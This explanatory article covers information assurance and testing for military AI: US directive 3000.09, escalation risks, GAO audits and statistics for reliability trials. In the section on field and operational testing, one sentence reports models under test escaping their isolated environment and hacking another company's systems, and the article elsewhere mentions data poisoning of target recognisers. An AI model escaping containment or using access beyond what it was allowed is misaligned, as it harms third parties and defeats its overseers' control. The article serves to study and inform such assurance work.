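# Information assurance for military AI: confirming that fielded systems behave as intended, and avoiding unintended escalation

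## What is being assured, and what can go wrong

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify targets in images, advise commanders and steer weapons. Information assurance for military AI aims to give those forces sound reasons to believe that a system will do in combat what it did in tests, even while an opponent tries to disrupt it. The subject also covers opponents' AI, because jamming, deceiving or hacking those systems can make them act in ways that neither side wanted. A technical failure on either side can start or widen a conflict.

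In April 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War) revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the unpublished text, and their story, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the same doctrine, humans currently initiate those actions. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the reply is compatible with the passage about possible future systems. Most of the public evidence on these matters is American, as are most of the definitions below, and other militaries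 may define the terms differently.

### Secure information and correct behaviour

The *information assurance* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the usual definition: measures that protect information and information systems by ensuring five properties. Availability means that authorised users can reach the information when they need it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with it. Authentication means that a user or message is confirmed as genuine. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the information. Non-repudiation means that a sender cannot deny having sent a message.

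On 14 March 2014, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014), instruction 8500.01, officially replaced the term "information assurance" with "cybersecurity" throughout the department. In *DoD Instructions Lead to Change in Cybersecurity Term* (2014), a notice from that August, the US Navy's chief information officer said that the new term covers more than the old one. The official definition of cybersecurity, in Health.mil's *Cybersecurity* (2015), keeps all five properties and adds preventing damage to computers and communications systems and restoring them. The difference is smaller than the notice suggests, because the full definition of information assurance in the NIST glossary already includes restoring systems after an attack.

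All five properties matter for an AI system. If an intruder can alter a model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its output), then tests of the original are little evidence of how the altered copy will behave. If an opponent's engineers can read the parameters, they can take their time searching for inputs that produce errors. A drone has to authenticate its orders, and after a bad strike investigators need records that nobody can disown.

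A model can be wrong even when all five properties hold. Suppose that a camera takes a sharp picture of an ambulance in snow, and an encrypted link carries the picture intact to the right computer. An unaltered model could still label the ambulance a missile launcher because its training data included few ambulances in snow. Researchers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers trained and tested a model and the data it receives in use. An opponent can also cause an error with an inflatable decoy, without breaking into any computer or altering the picture. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say more generally that nobody can guarantee that a probabilistic AI system, one that makes predictions from patterns in data, will behave exactly as intended.

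The Pentagon's rules treat security and behaviour separately. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), refers to instruction 8500.01 for cybersecurity and also requires realistic testing, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. A target recogniser specified to find 95 of every 100 tanks in clear daylight photographs could do so and pass verification, but fail validation because the brigade that needs it fights at night.

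### Three kinds of military AI

Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 directive at least has a definition that people can apply, which is that an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx gun on US warships is an example. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles, because the crew would have only seconds to approve each shot. It counts as autonomous even though a sailor can switch it off, because the directive includes supervised weapons. Phalanx long predates modern machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous without much that people would now call AI.

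A decision-support system gives people assessments, targets or options but does not use force itself. US forces use one called the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite, drone and other data on a single map and flags possible targets for people to examine.

An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory, without being told each step. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The categories overlap, since Agent Network is an agentic system used for decision support.

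Agentic systems need their own category because it is harder to define exactly what is being tested. Richard and colleagues separate three levels: the model; the agent, which is the model plus its memory, its tools and the software loop that runs it; and the deployed system, in which several agents work with operators inside an organisation. At the agent level, each output becomes the next input, so a small early variation can change everything after it. An agent that keeps its memory also differs from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change. At the deployed-system level, some behaviour appears only when the parts work together, and testers cannot trace it to any one of them.

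### From the sensor to the opponent

A drone watching a road might send camera images to a model, which labels one vehicle as a missile launcher. A display puts the label on a map. An operator approves a strike, a munition is launched, and the opponent's commanders decide what the strike meant and how to respond.

The Pentagon's directive lists causes of failure including coding errors, broken communications, human mistakes, jamming (drowning a signal in noise), spoofing (sending a counterfeit signal), decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. These can arise at every stage. The entries below are examples.

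| Stage | Malfunction or surprise | Enemy action | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Fog blurs the picture | Troops put out an inflatable launcher | A planner sends the drone to the wrong road |
| Model | The vehicle resembles nothing in the training data | A saboteur has corrupted the training data (data poisoning) | Engineers mislabelled the training pictures |
| Display | A coding error hides the low-confidence warning | An intruder moves the symbol on the map | Designers chose a symbol that crews misread |
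| Operator | The link to headquarters drops, so no second opinion arrives | A forged message reports an imminent attack | The operator accepts the label without checking it |
| Weapon | A fin jams in flight | Spoofed navigation signals pull the munition off course | The crew enters the wrong coordinates |
| Opponent | A warning system overstates the size of the strike | Leaders choose to treat a mistake as an attack | Commanders take an accident for an order |

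Cybersecurity helps against intruders, saboteurs and forged messages, but it does nothing about errors caused by fog, inflatable decoy launchers or mislabelled pictures. These errors also become harder to see as they pass through the system. An operator may see a red symbol on a map with no indication that fog had obscured the camera's view.

With decision support, a person sees the system's output before any weapon fires and can still stop the strike. With an autonomous weapon, people exercise most of their judgement earlier, when a commander chooses where, when and for how long to activate it. After that, the weapon fires based on the model's label unless a supervisor notices an error in time to stop it.

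### Unintended engagement and escalation

An unintended engagement is the use of force against a person or object that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The Pentagon's definition includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may fire) and the commander's intent. A weapon can work perfectly and still cause an unintended engagement, as when a missile hits a school bus that the operator mistook for a missile launcher. Some malfunctions, such as a missile failing to launch, do not cause one.

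The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It explicitly rules out reading this as a demand for zero unintended engagements, which a weapon could meet by never firing. The definition gives no figure for what is acceptable.

Whether a wrong strike then widens a conflict depends on how the other side interprets it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict that crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995, NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target in western Bosnia purely because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian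 and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

Escalation can come about in three ways:

- Accidental escalation results from a failure or an act that leaders did not order. In August 1940 German bombers that had lost their way dropped bombs on central London, against orders, and British bombers attacked Berlin the following night.
- Inadvertent escalation results from an intended act that crosses a line the actor did not see or misjudged. In 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea after Washington had dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention, and China entered the war.
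- Deliberate escalation is a choice. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British war economy.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter leaders who are weighing a deliberate escalation. As the RAND monograph points out, threats are no use against inadvertent escalation, because the leaders do not realise that they are making a choice; somebody has to tell them which actions the other side would regard as escalation. Neither threats nor explanations beforehand prevent accidental escalation, since no leader decided on it. Reducing failures helps, as does having enough time to explain a failure before the other side responds. Better assurance of one's own systems therefore helps most directly with accidental escalation.

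A single incident can combine an intended act, an accident and a deliberate response. Suppose one side jams the other's air defences and regards this as routine. A battery that can no longer identify aircraft shoots down an airliner. The first side's leaders assume that somebody ordered the shot, and retaliate. CSET analysts count interference with an adversary's AI among the possible triggers of accidental escalation.

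### Claim, evidence and argument

Engineers use an assurance case to set out why they trust a system. It has a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim in the field. For the drone above, the claim might be that in one particular valley, by day and in summer, the model mistakes fewer than one civilian truck in a thousand for a launcher. The place, time of day and season make up the system's operating envelope. The evidence might be a trial with several thousand trucks on a test range at home. The engineers then have to argue that those trucks are representative of the trucks in the valley because the vehicles are of similar makes, the dust and light are alike, and nobody in the valley is disguising launchers as trucks.

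The argument linking the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. Richard and colleagues warn that without it, a claim and a pile of evidence look like assurance even though nobody has examined the inference. Test evidence comes from a particular version of the system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures, and each of these has to correspond to what happens in service. Testing collects the data, and evaluation judges it against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule.

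The same group reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the argument is the weak point for agentic systems. They think the published methods do not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave, though narrower claims, with tight limits on the mission, may hold up once the methods mature. They also interviewed experts but did not test a fielded system, so their result concerns what anyone could currently demonstrate about a system like Agent Network, not how well it works.

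### Why the opponent's side is harder

An assurance case depends on access to the system. A military's engineers can put their own software through the same trial a thousand times, read the logs, change one condition and run it again. They can also watch operators use it. They can do almost none of this with an opponent's system. They can learn a radar's frequencies by listening to it, and they may recover the software from a captured drone, but the opponent can change that software the following week, and its crews' orders on when to fire are secret.

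The people who decide how to respond are also hard to predict, and their decisions can be misread even in hindsight. *Dangerous Thresholds* cites research in Chinese records suggesting that Beijing's threshold for entering the Korean War was the 38th parallel. Historians had long assumed that the trigger was the advance towards the Yalu river, far to the north on the Chinese border. The monograph also says that US analysts cannot predict with certainty how their own government would react to the deliberate destruction of its satellites.

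A claim such as "if we jam this battery, it will stop firing" rests on limited intelligence and an analogy with one's own equipment. The battery might stop, or it might switch to a mode in which it fires at anything that approaches. The side doing the jamming may have no way to find out which will happen before it jams the battery in a real operation.

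## What must be shown before fielding, and who decides

The American rules for approving autonomous weapons are in directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, or by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so this section uses the 2023 edition. The directive is an internal order signed by the deputy secretary of defense, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

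### Which systems the directive covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through use. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count as a selection. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against the tank column on the north road, but autonomous when she sends it to find and destroy any tank of a certain model in the valley.

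The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes any system that is not a weapon, and therefore most decision-support software, including the Maven Smart System. Software that points out or ranks targets is covered when it is part of a weapon but not when it runs on a headquarters computer, even if the operator relies on it just as heavily. A commander could strike the wrong vehicle on a recommendation from software that no weapon review had examined.

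### What the tests have to show

Testing must support the claim that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

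Testing against an adaptive adversary requires someone to play the enemy. If testers fly the same target drone along the same path fifty times, they learn only how the weapon copes with an opponent who never changes. A real opponent might watch the first few shots and come in lower. Under the phrase about countermeasures, which is new in the 2023 edition, testers don't have to prepare for every imaginable trick. They still have to guess which tricks are practicable, and the guess may be out of date by the time troops have the weapon.

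The limit on area is also new. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition mentioned only time, so a munition that followed a truck into the next valley could have met the old wording if it hit the truck within the time allowed.

In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons met these standards. The most discussed change, made in 2023, was to replace "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence". Suppose an anti-drone gun goes through 200 trials with friendly helicopters nearby and never fires at one. A tester cannot honestly sign a statement ensuring that it never will, because the next trial might go differently. In practice, she would probably take "ensure" to mean "do a thorough job", which leaves her with no way to know when to stop testing. If she has to provide sufficient confidence, she can report 200 trials without a wrong shot, describe the conditions, and state how high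 the true error rate could still be. Somebody else must then decide whether that rate is low enough.

The newer wording more accurately reflects what tests can do. It is also easier to satisfy on paper, since the person signing can interpret "sufficient" however they like. The directive sets no figure, but it ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The 2023 section on testing still uses the old verb, opening with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

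### Turning an aim into requirements

A commander might want a gun that will "engage only hostile drones near this base". Nobody can test that as it stands, because it leaves open how near is near and how the gun is to recognise hostility. The directive makes senior officials responsible for turning aims into "concrete, testable requirements". With invented numbers, the requirements for this gun might look like this:

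| Requirement | Trial |
|---|---|
| The gun fires only at objects within 3 km of the base and below 500 m | Pilots fly target drones along both sides of the boundary |
| It fires at fewer than 1 in 1,000 friendly drones, crewed aircraft and birds | Friendly aircraft come and go while the gun is tracking but cannot shoot, and testers count the shots it would have taken |
| It stops at least 90 of every 100 attacking drones before they come within 400 m | A team attacks singly and in groups, by day and night, choosing its own routes |
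| It still meets the 1-in-1,000 limit under interference | The same team jams its sensors and imitates the friendly identification signal |
| If it loses track of a target it holds fire and alerts the operator, whose stop command works within half a second | Testers break the track at random moments, and ordinary crews give the stop command |

The second and third requirements have to go together, because a gun that never fired would meet the second. The limits also need checking against daily operations at the base. If 200 friendly aircraft pass each day, a gun with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would fire on a friendly aircraft about every five days, which no commander would accept. Supporting a claim that errors are rare takes a large number of trials.

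"Hostile" is the hardest word to define in the commander's sentence, because no sensor measures intent. Engineers might settle for defining a hostile drone as any small drone that does not return the friendly identification signal. That definition would include a television crew's drone or a farmer's. The gun could then pass verification with excellent scores but fail validation at a base on the edge of a town. If the commander does not decide whether the gun should shoot at unidentified civilian drones, a software engineer will decide by default.

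### Two reviews, the exemptions and the waiver

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, which starts after the preliminary design, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior US officer) take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, even if the people running the programme call it a prototype, but does not include using it in exercises or experiments.

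These are the main points that the officials have to verify:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the real interface and training |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
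| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Officials can still change the design cheaply at the first review, but they have only plans to look at. By the second review they have evidence, but the Pentagon has spent most of the development money and commanders are waiting for the weapon.

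A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", which makes the rule hard to apply to machine learning, because engineers may retrain a model every few weeks. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a military service or agency asks.

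Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews altogether:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by firing at equipment in sudden or mass attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels by firing at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

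The gun in the example and Phalanx would both fall under the second exemption as long as an operator supervises them. The third exemption, added in 2023, is looser because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massive. Attacking "equipment" can also endanger people, since an aircraft is equipment and may have a pilot in it.

An exemption removes only the senior reviews. The directive's testing rules still apply to every weapon it covers, whichever procurement route the programme takes.

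In cases of urgent military need, any one of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. Under the 2012 edition, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph, unaffected by the waiver, still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The testing rules are also separate, so a service with a waiver must still test its weapon, but three senior officials no longer have to review the results before troops use it.

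### What auditors found in ten projects

For AI that is not a weapon, the Pentagon relies mainly on a policy it calls Responsible AI. The policy is based on ethical principles from 2020, a 2021 memo with six tenets, and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work. The tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, but they are weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led a review of the policy by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo" and "not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

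The review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 14 October 2026. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Careful teams identify risks, although press coverage treats this finding as a bad sign. The four officials whose teams had identified none may be running harmless projects, or their teams may not have looked for risks.

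Four officials gave the auditors a more troubling answer, that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes words this as "no requirements" matching the tenets, which would mean that the documents omitted the tenets rather than contradicted them. Either way, a tester working from those requirements has no reason to check whether a system meets the tenets.

Seven officials said that somebody would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may have closed since. Not knowing would be unacceptable for a weapon under directive 3000.09, because the service that owns the weapon must provide for monitoring, whereas for decision-support software it departs only from a memo.

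Ten projects cannot show how common any of this is, and GAO cautioned against generalising from its sample. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was higher. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The answers also came from officials describing their own projects. The survey does establish that such gaps existed by the summer of 2025, several months before the Pentagon's latest push for speed.

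The review's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 lines of work were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during the gap.

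In the survey, the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. If a company withholds that information, government testers can only observe what the model does.

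The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October.

### The rules in 2026

A January 2026 strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for an "AI-first" force and sets new timelines for AI development. It also changes what Responsible AI means. According to GAO's summary, the Pentagon is now to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses.

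Those company policies had led to a serious dispute. AP reported that the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Whatever the courts rule, the policy is that people inside the government should decide what a system is fit to do, without being restricted by a supplier's doubts. A supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than anyone, but a commander cannot plan a campaign around software that its maker might forbid him to use halfway through.

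Trump's memo of 5 June continues in the same direction. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the memo tells agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. It also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it for security and reliability. Contracts must prevent adversaries and suppliers from disabling a system or materially modifying it. The memo orders the update of directive 3000.09 and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Mondaq's analysis suggests that the update could radically change American policy, but this is a guess because the updated text did not exist at the time. The annual review could equally be used to tighten the rules.

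Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach an initial capability. Its planners are to discuss acquisition powers for the command with Congress by the end of December. If the command buys its own weapons, the 2023 directive will apply to it as it does to the services, because the directive covers every organisation in the department. The number of officials available for the senior reviews will stay the same.

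Some members of Congress want firmer rules. In a letter of 21 September, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons objected that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Reed has also called on Congress to set its own standards. A statute would last longer than a directive because a defense secretary could not revoke it.

### Is testing too slow?

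Hegseth made the case for speed in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026. He complained of "committee cycles measured in months and years" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay does harm people. If drones attack a base every night, each extra month of trials leaves the crews there without a gun that might have protected them despite its mistakes.

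Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing is how troops learn what a system can and cannot do. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets in future, but he said people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it".

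Daniels is right about a system that does not work, since fielding it early helps nobody, but he is less convincing about one that works fairly well. The gun in the example might stop 80 of 100 drones today and 90 after six more months of work, and the crews at the base might reasonably want it now.

But the case for urgency is strongest for defensive weapons, and the directive already exempts most of those from the senior reviews. The waiver covers other urgent needs. Hegseth's argument is therefore a weak reason to loosen the reviews for weapons that still need them, such as a drone that searches for targets far from any base. It is a stronger argument against repeat reviews, because an opponent can change tactics in a week, and two rounds of approval for each substantial update would leave troops with an outdated model.

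Some delay also comes from the way the Pentagon organises its tests. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* covers a separate audit, which compared the Pentagon with companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for its largest weapon programmes mostly lacked these practices. A fault takes far less time to fix in the first design than in a finished weapon, so more early testing could shorten the whole programme. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the auditors' thirteen recommendations, agreed in part with five and rejected one.

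The Pentagon has cut the staff of the office that checks operational tests independently of the services. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

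Under the directive, this office still oversees standards for realistic operational testing, approves the test plans of major programmes, and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standards. With half its former staff, it must either oversee fewer weapons or examine each one less closely. In both cases, the services judge more of their own tests. Outsiders are therefore less likely to notice if a test has become worse, though the staff cut does not prove that any has.

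### Britain, China and Russia

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI across defence, so software that recommends targets comes under the same policy as a weapon that selects them. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. On paper, these rules close the gap that directive 3000.09 leaves around decision support.

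Little is public about how China and Russia approve military AI. Both governments have made general statements about human control of weapons, but outsiders cannot learn from these which official must approve a weapon or what it must do in trials first. American planners who face a Chinese or Russian system therefore have to guess how well its makers tested it.

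## How testing produces evidence, and how much is enough

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" without giving a number of trials. The anti-drone gun fired no wrong shots in 200 trials, but at the usual 95% confidence level, explained below, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At a base where 200 friendly aircraft pass each day, such a gun could fire at three of them daily. More error-free trials would lower this upper limit, provided the test conditions resemble those in which troops will use the gun.

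### From stored pictures to an opposing force

Testers usually start with held-out data, which are pictures or recordings not used to train the model. A computer can score a model on a million pictures overnight and repeat the same test after every change. The score applies only to pictures like those in the test set, and careless separation of the data can inflate it. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if engineers split frames at random between training and testing, many test frames will nearly match training frames. Holding out whole videos is safer, and holding out all the data from some locations is safer still.

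Testing repeatedly on the same pictures also inflates the score. If engineers try fifty versions of a model on one collection and keep the best, they have partly selected the version that happens to suit that collection. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, addresses this by requiring four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, adjust its settings with another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. This set shares no items with the others and must include conditions new to the model.

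In a simulation, testers can create situations that nobody could film, such as forty drones attacking while an airliner crosses behind them. They can do this without hurting anyone, then move the sun and run the attack again. But a simulation cannot reveal failures caused by things its programmers left out. If nobody modelled the glare from wet concrete, for example, the tests will not show whether that glare interferes with the gun's camera.

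The next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, connects the weapon's real computer, and sometimes its sensors, to simulated signals. This exposes faults in timing and electronics. It also shows whether the model's output changed when engineers compressed the model to fit a drone's small computer. The scene is still artificial, so glare that was missing from the simulation is missing here too.

A field trial uses the real gun in real weather with real aircraft, so it can expose failures that no programmer thought of. But field trials are slow. At twenty passes a day, 3,000 passes take five months. They also can't cover every situation, because safety officers forbid the most dangerous ones and a test range has only one landscape.

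In an operational test, ordinary troops use the system on a realistic mission while another unit acts as the opposing force. Testers learn whether the crew understands the display and whether the opposing force can find a way past the gun. Good results at earlier stages don't guarantee success here. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. A new model might spot more drones in each frame but slow the crew down by filling the screen with doubtful ones. Each operational test occupies whole units for days, so few are run, and the opposing force can only guess how a foreign army would fight.

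A test can itself cause harm. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Checking a simulation against reality

Because field trials are scarce, most evidence about rare situations comes from simulation, and testers have to show that the simulated results hold in the field. They choose situations they can stage both on the range and on the computer, record what the simulation predicts, run the field trial and compare the results. Suppose the simulated gun detects a small drone at 900 m and the real one detects it at 600 m. The modellers then look for what they left out, perhaps haze. After correcting the simulation, they need new field trials to check it, because they adjusted it to match the old ones.

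For software that recognises images, testers can check a simulation by comparing each real image with its simulated version. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a dataset that pairs radar images of ten classes of target with carefully simulated versions of the same images. If the simulation is good enough for testing, a recogniser should give the same answers, including the same wrong answers, on both images in a pair. Testers can't judge this by eye, because a model may depend on patterns of noise that people ignore.

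The same study also uses measured images of two of the classes from a much steeper angle, where the targets cast less shadow. A simulation could match reality closely at the shallow angle and still be wrong at the steep one. Validation therefore holds only for the range of conditions the testers compared and the purpose they had in mind. A simulation that predicts detection distance well may be useless for estimating how often the gun mistakes a bird for a drone. This is why the Pentagon's manual also requires accreditation, an official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a particular use.

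Simulation is most useful where field trials are impossible, but nobody can check its results there directly. Testers cannot stage a forty-drone attack, for example. They can check how a single drone flies and how the radar responds to two drones close together, then argue that forty would behave as the model predicts. That argument fails if the radar's software slows down once it has thirty objects to track, and tests with one or two drones would not reveal the slowdown.

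### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of trials. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude the failure rate p with confidence C, testers need a clean record so long that a system this bad would produce it with a probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the number of trials:

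n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2. When the maximum failure rate is small, the number of trials needed at 95% confidence is always close to 3 divided by that maximum.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is easy to misread as the probability that the system is good, but that probability also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

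If the plan allows one failure, the testers add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This has no neat solution, but a computer finds that n is about 4,740 for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Failure rate to exclude | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | about 470 |
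| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |

Before they start, testers have to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Suppose a team plans for 2,995 trials with no failures, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740 trials with one failure allowed. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials can now pass with either result, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the engineers repair the fault instead, they have a different system, and strictly the count starts again from zero.

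A good system can also fail the zero-failure test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 trials has half the allowed failure rate, yet it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. A programme manager who knows this has a reason to ask for a plan that allows some failures, even though it takes longer.

How much testing is enough depends on how often troops will use the system and how much harm a failure would do. If the commander of the base with 200 friendly aircraft a day would tolerate one wrong shot a year, the gun may fail once in 73,000 passes. Demonstrating that would take about 219,000 trials without a failure, or thirty years at twenty a day. No field trial alone can support such a claim. The engineers could claim lower reliability, or add a safeguard outside the model, such as locking the gun whenever a friendly flight is due.

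### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that trials are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the gun fails only when the sun is low and the air is hazy, and the team runs 300 passes a day for ten days. On a clear day, all 300 passes succeed for the same reason. In the worst case, where the weather alone decides the result, the team has effectively run ten trials, and ten trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above 26%.

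The dependence is usually weaker, and a rough statistical correction accounts for it. If trials come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, then n trials provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 100 groups of 30 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 770 independent ones. A record with no failures then rules out failure rates above roughly 1 in 260, instead of 1 in 1,000. Spreading the same 3,000 trials over more days and places would recover much of the lost evidence.

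The other assumption is that the trials resemble the situations the system will meet in use. The failure rate p depends on both the gun and the particular mixture of weather, aircraft and tactics it faces.

An adapting enemy breaks both assumptions. Suppose the gun misses any drone that approaches along one narrow path, and 1 in 10,000 approaches in the trials follow that path. The gun would probably pass the 2,995-trial test, and the result would be correct, because its failure rate in that mixture is well below 1 in 1,000. An opponent who discovers the path will send every drone along it, and the unchanged gun's failure rate will rise from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%.

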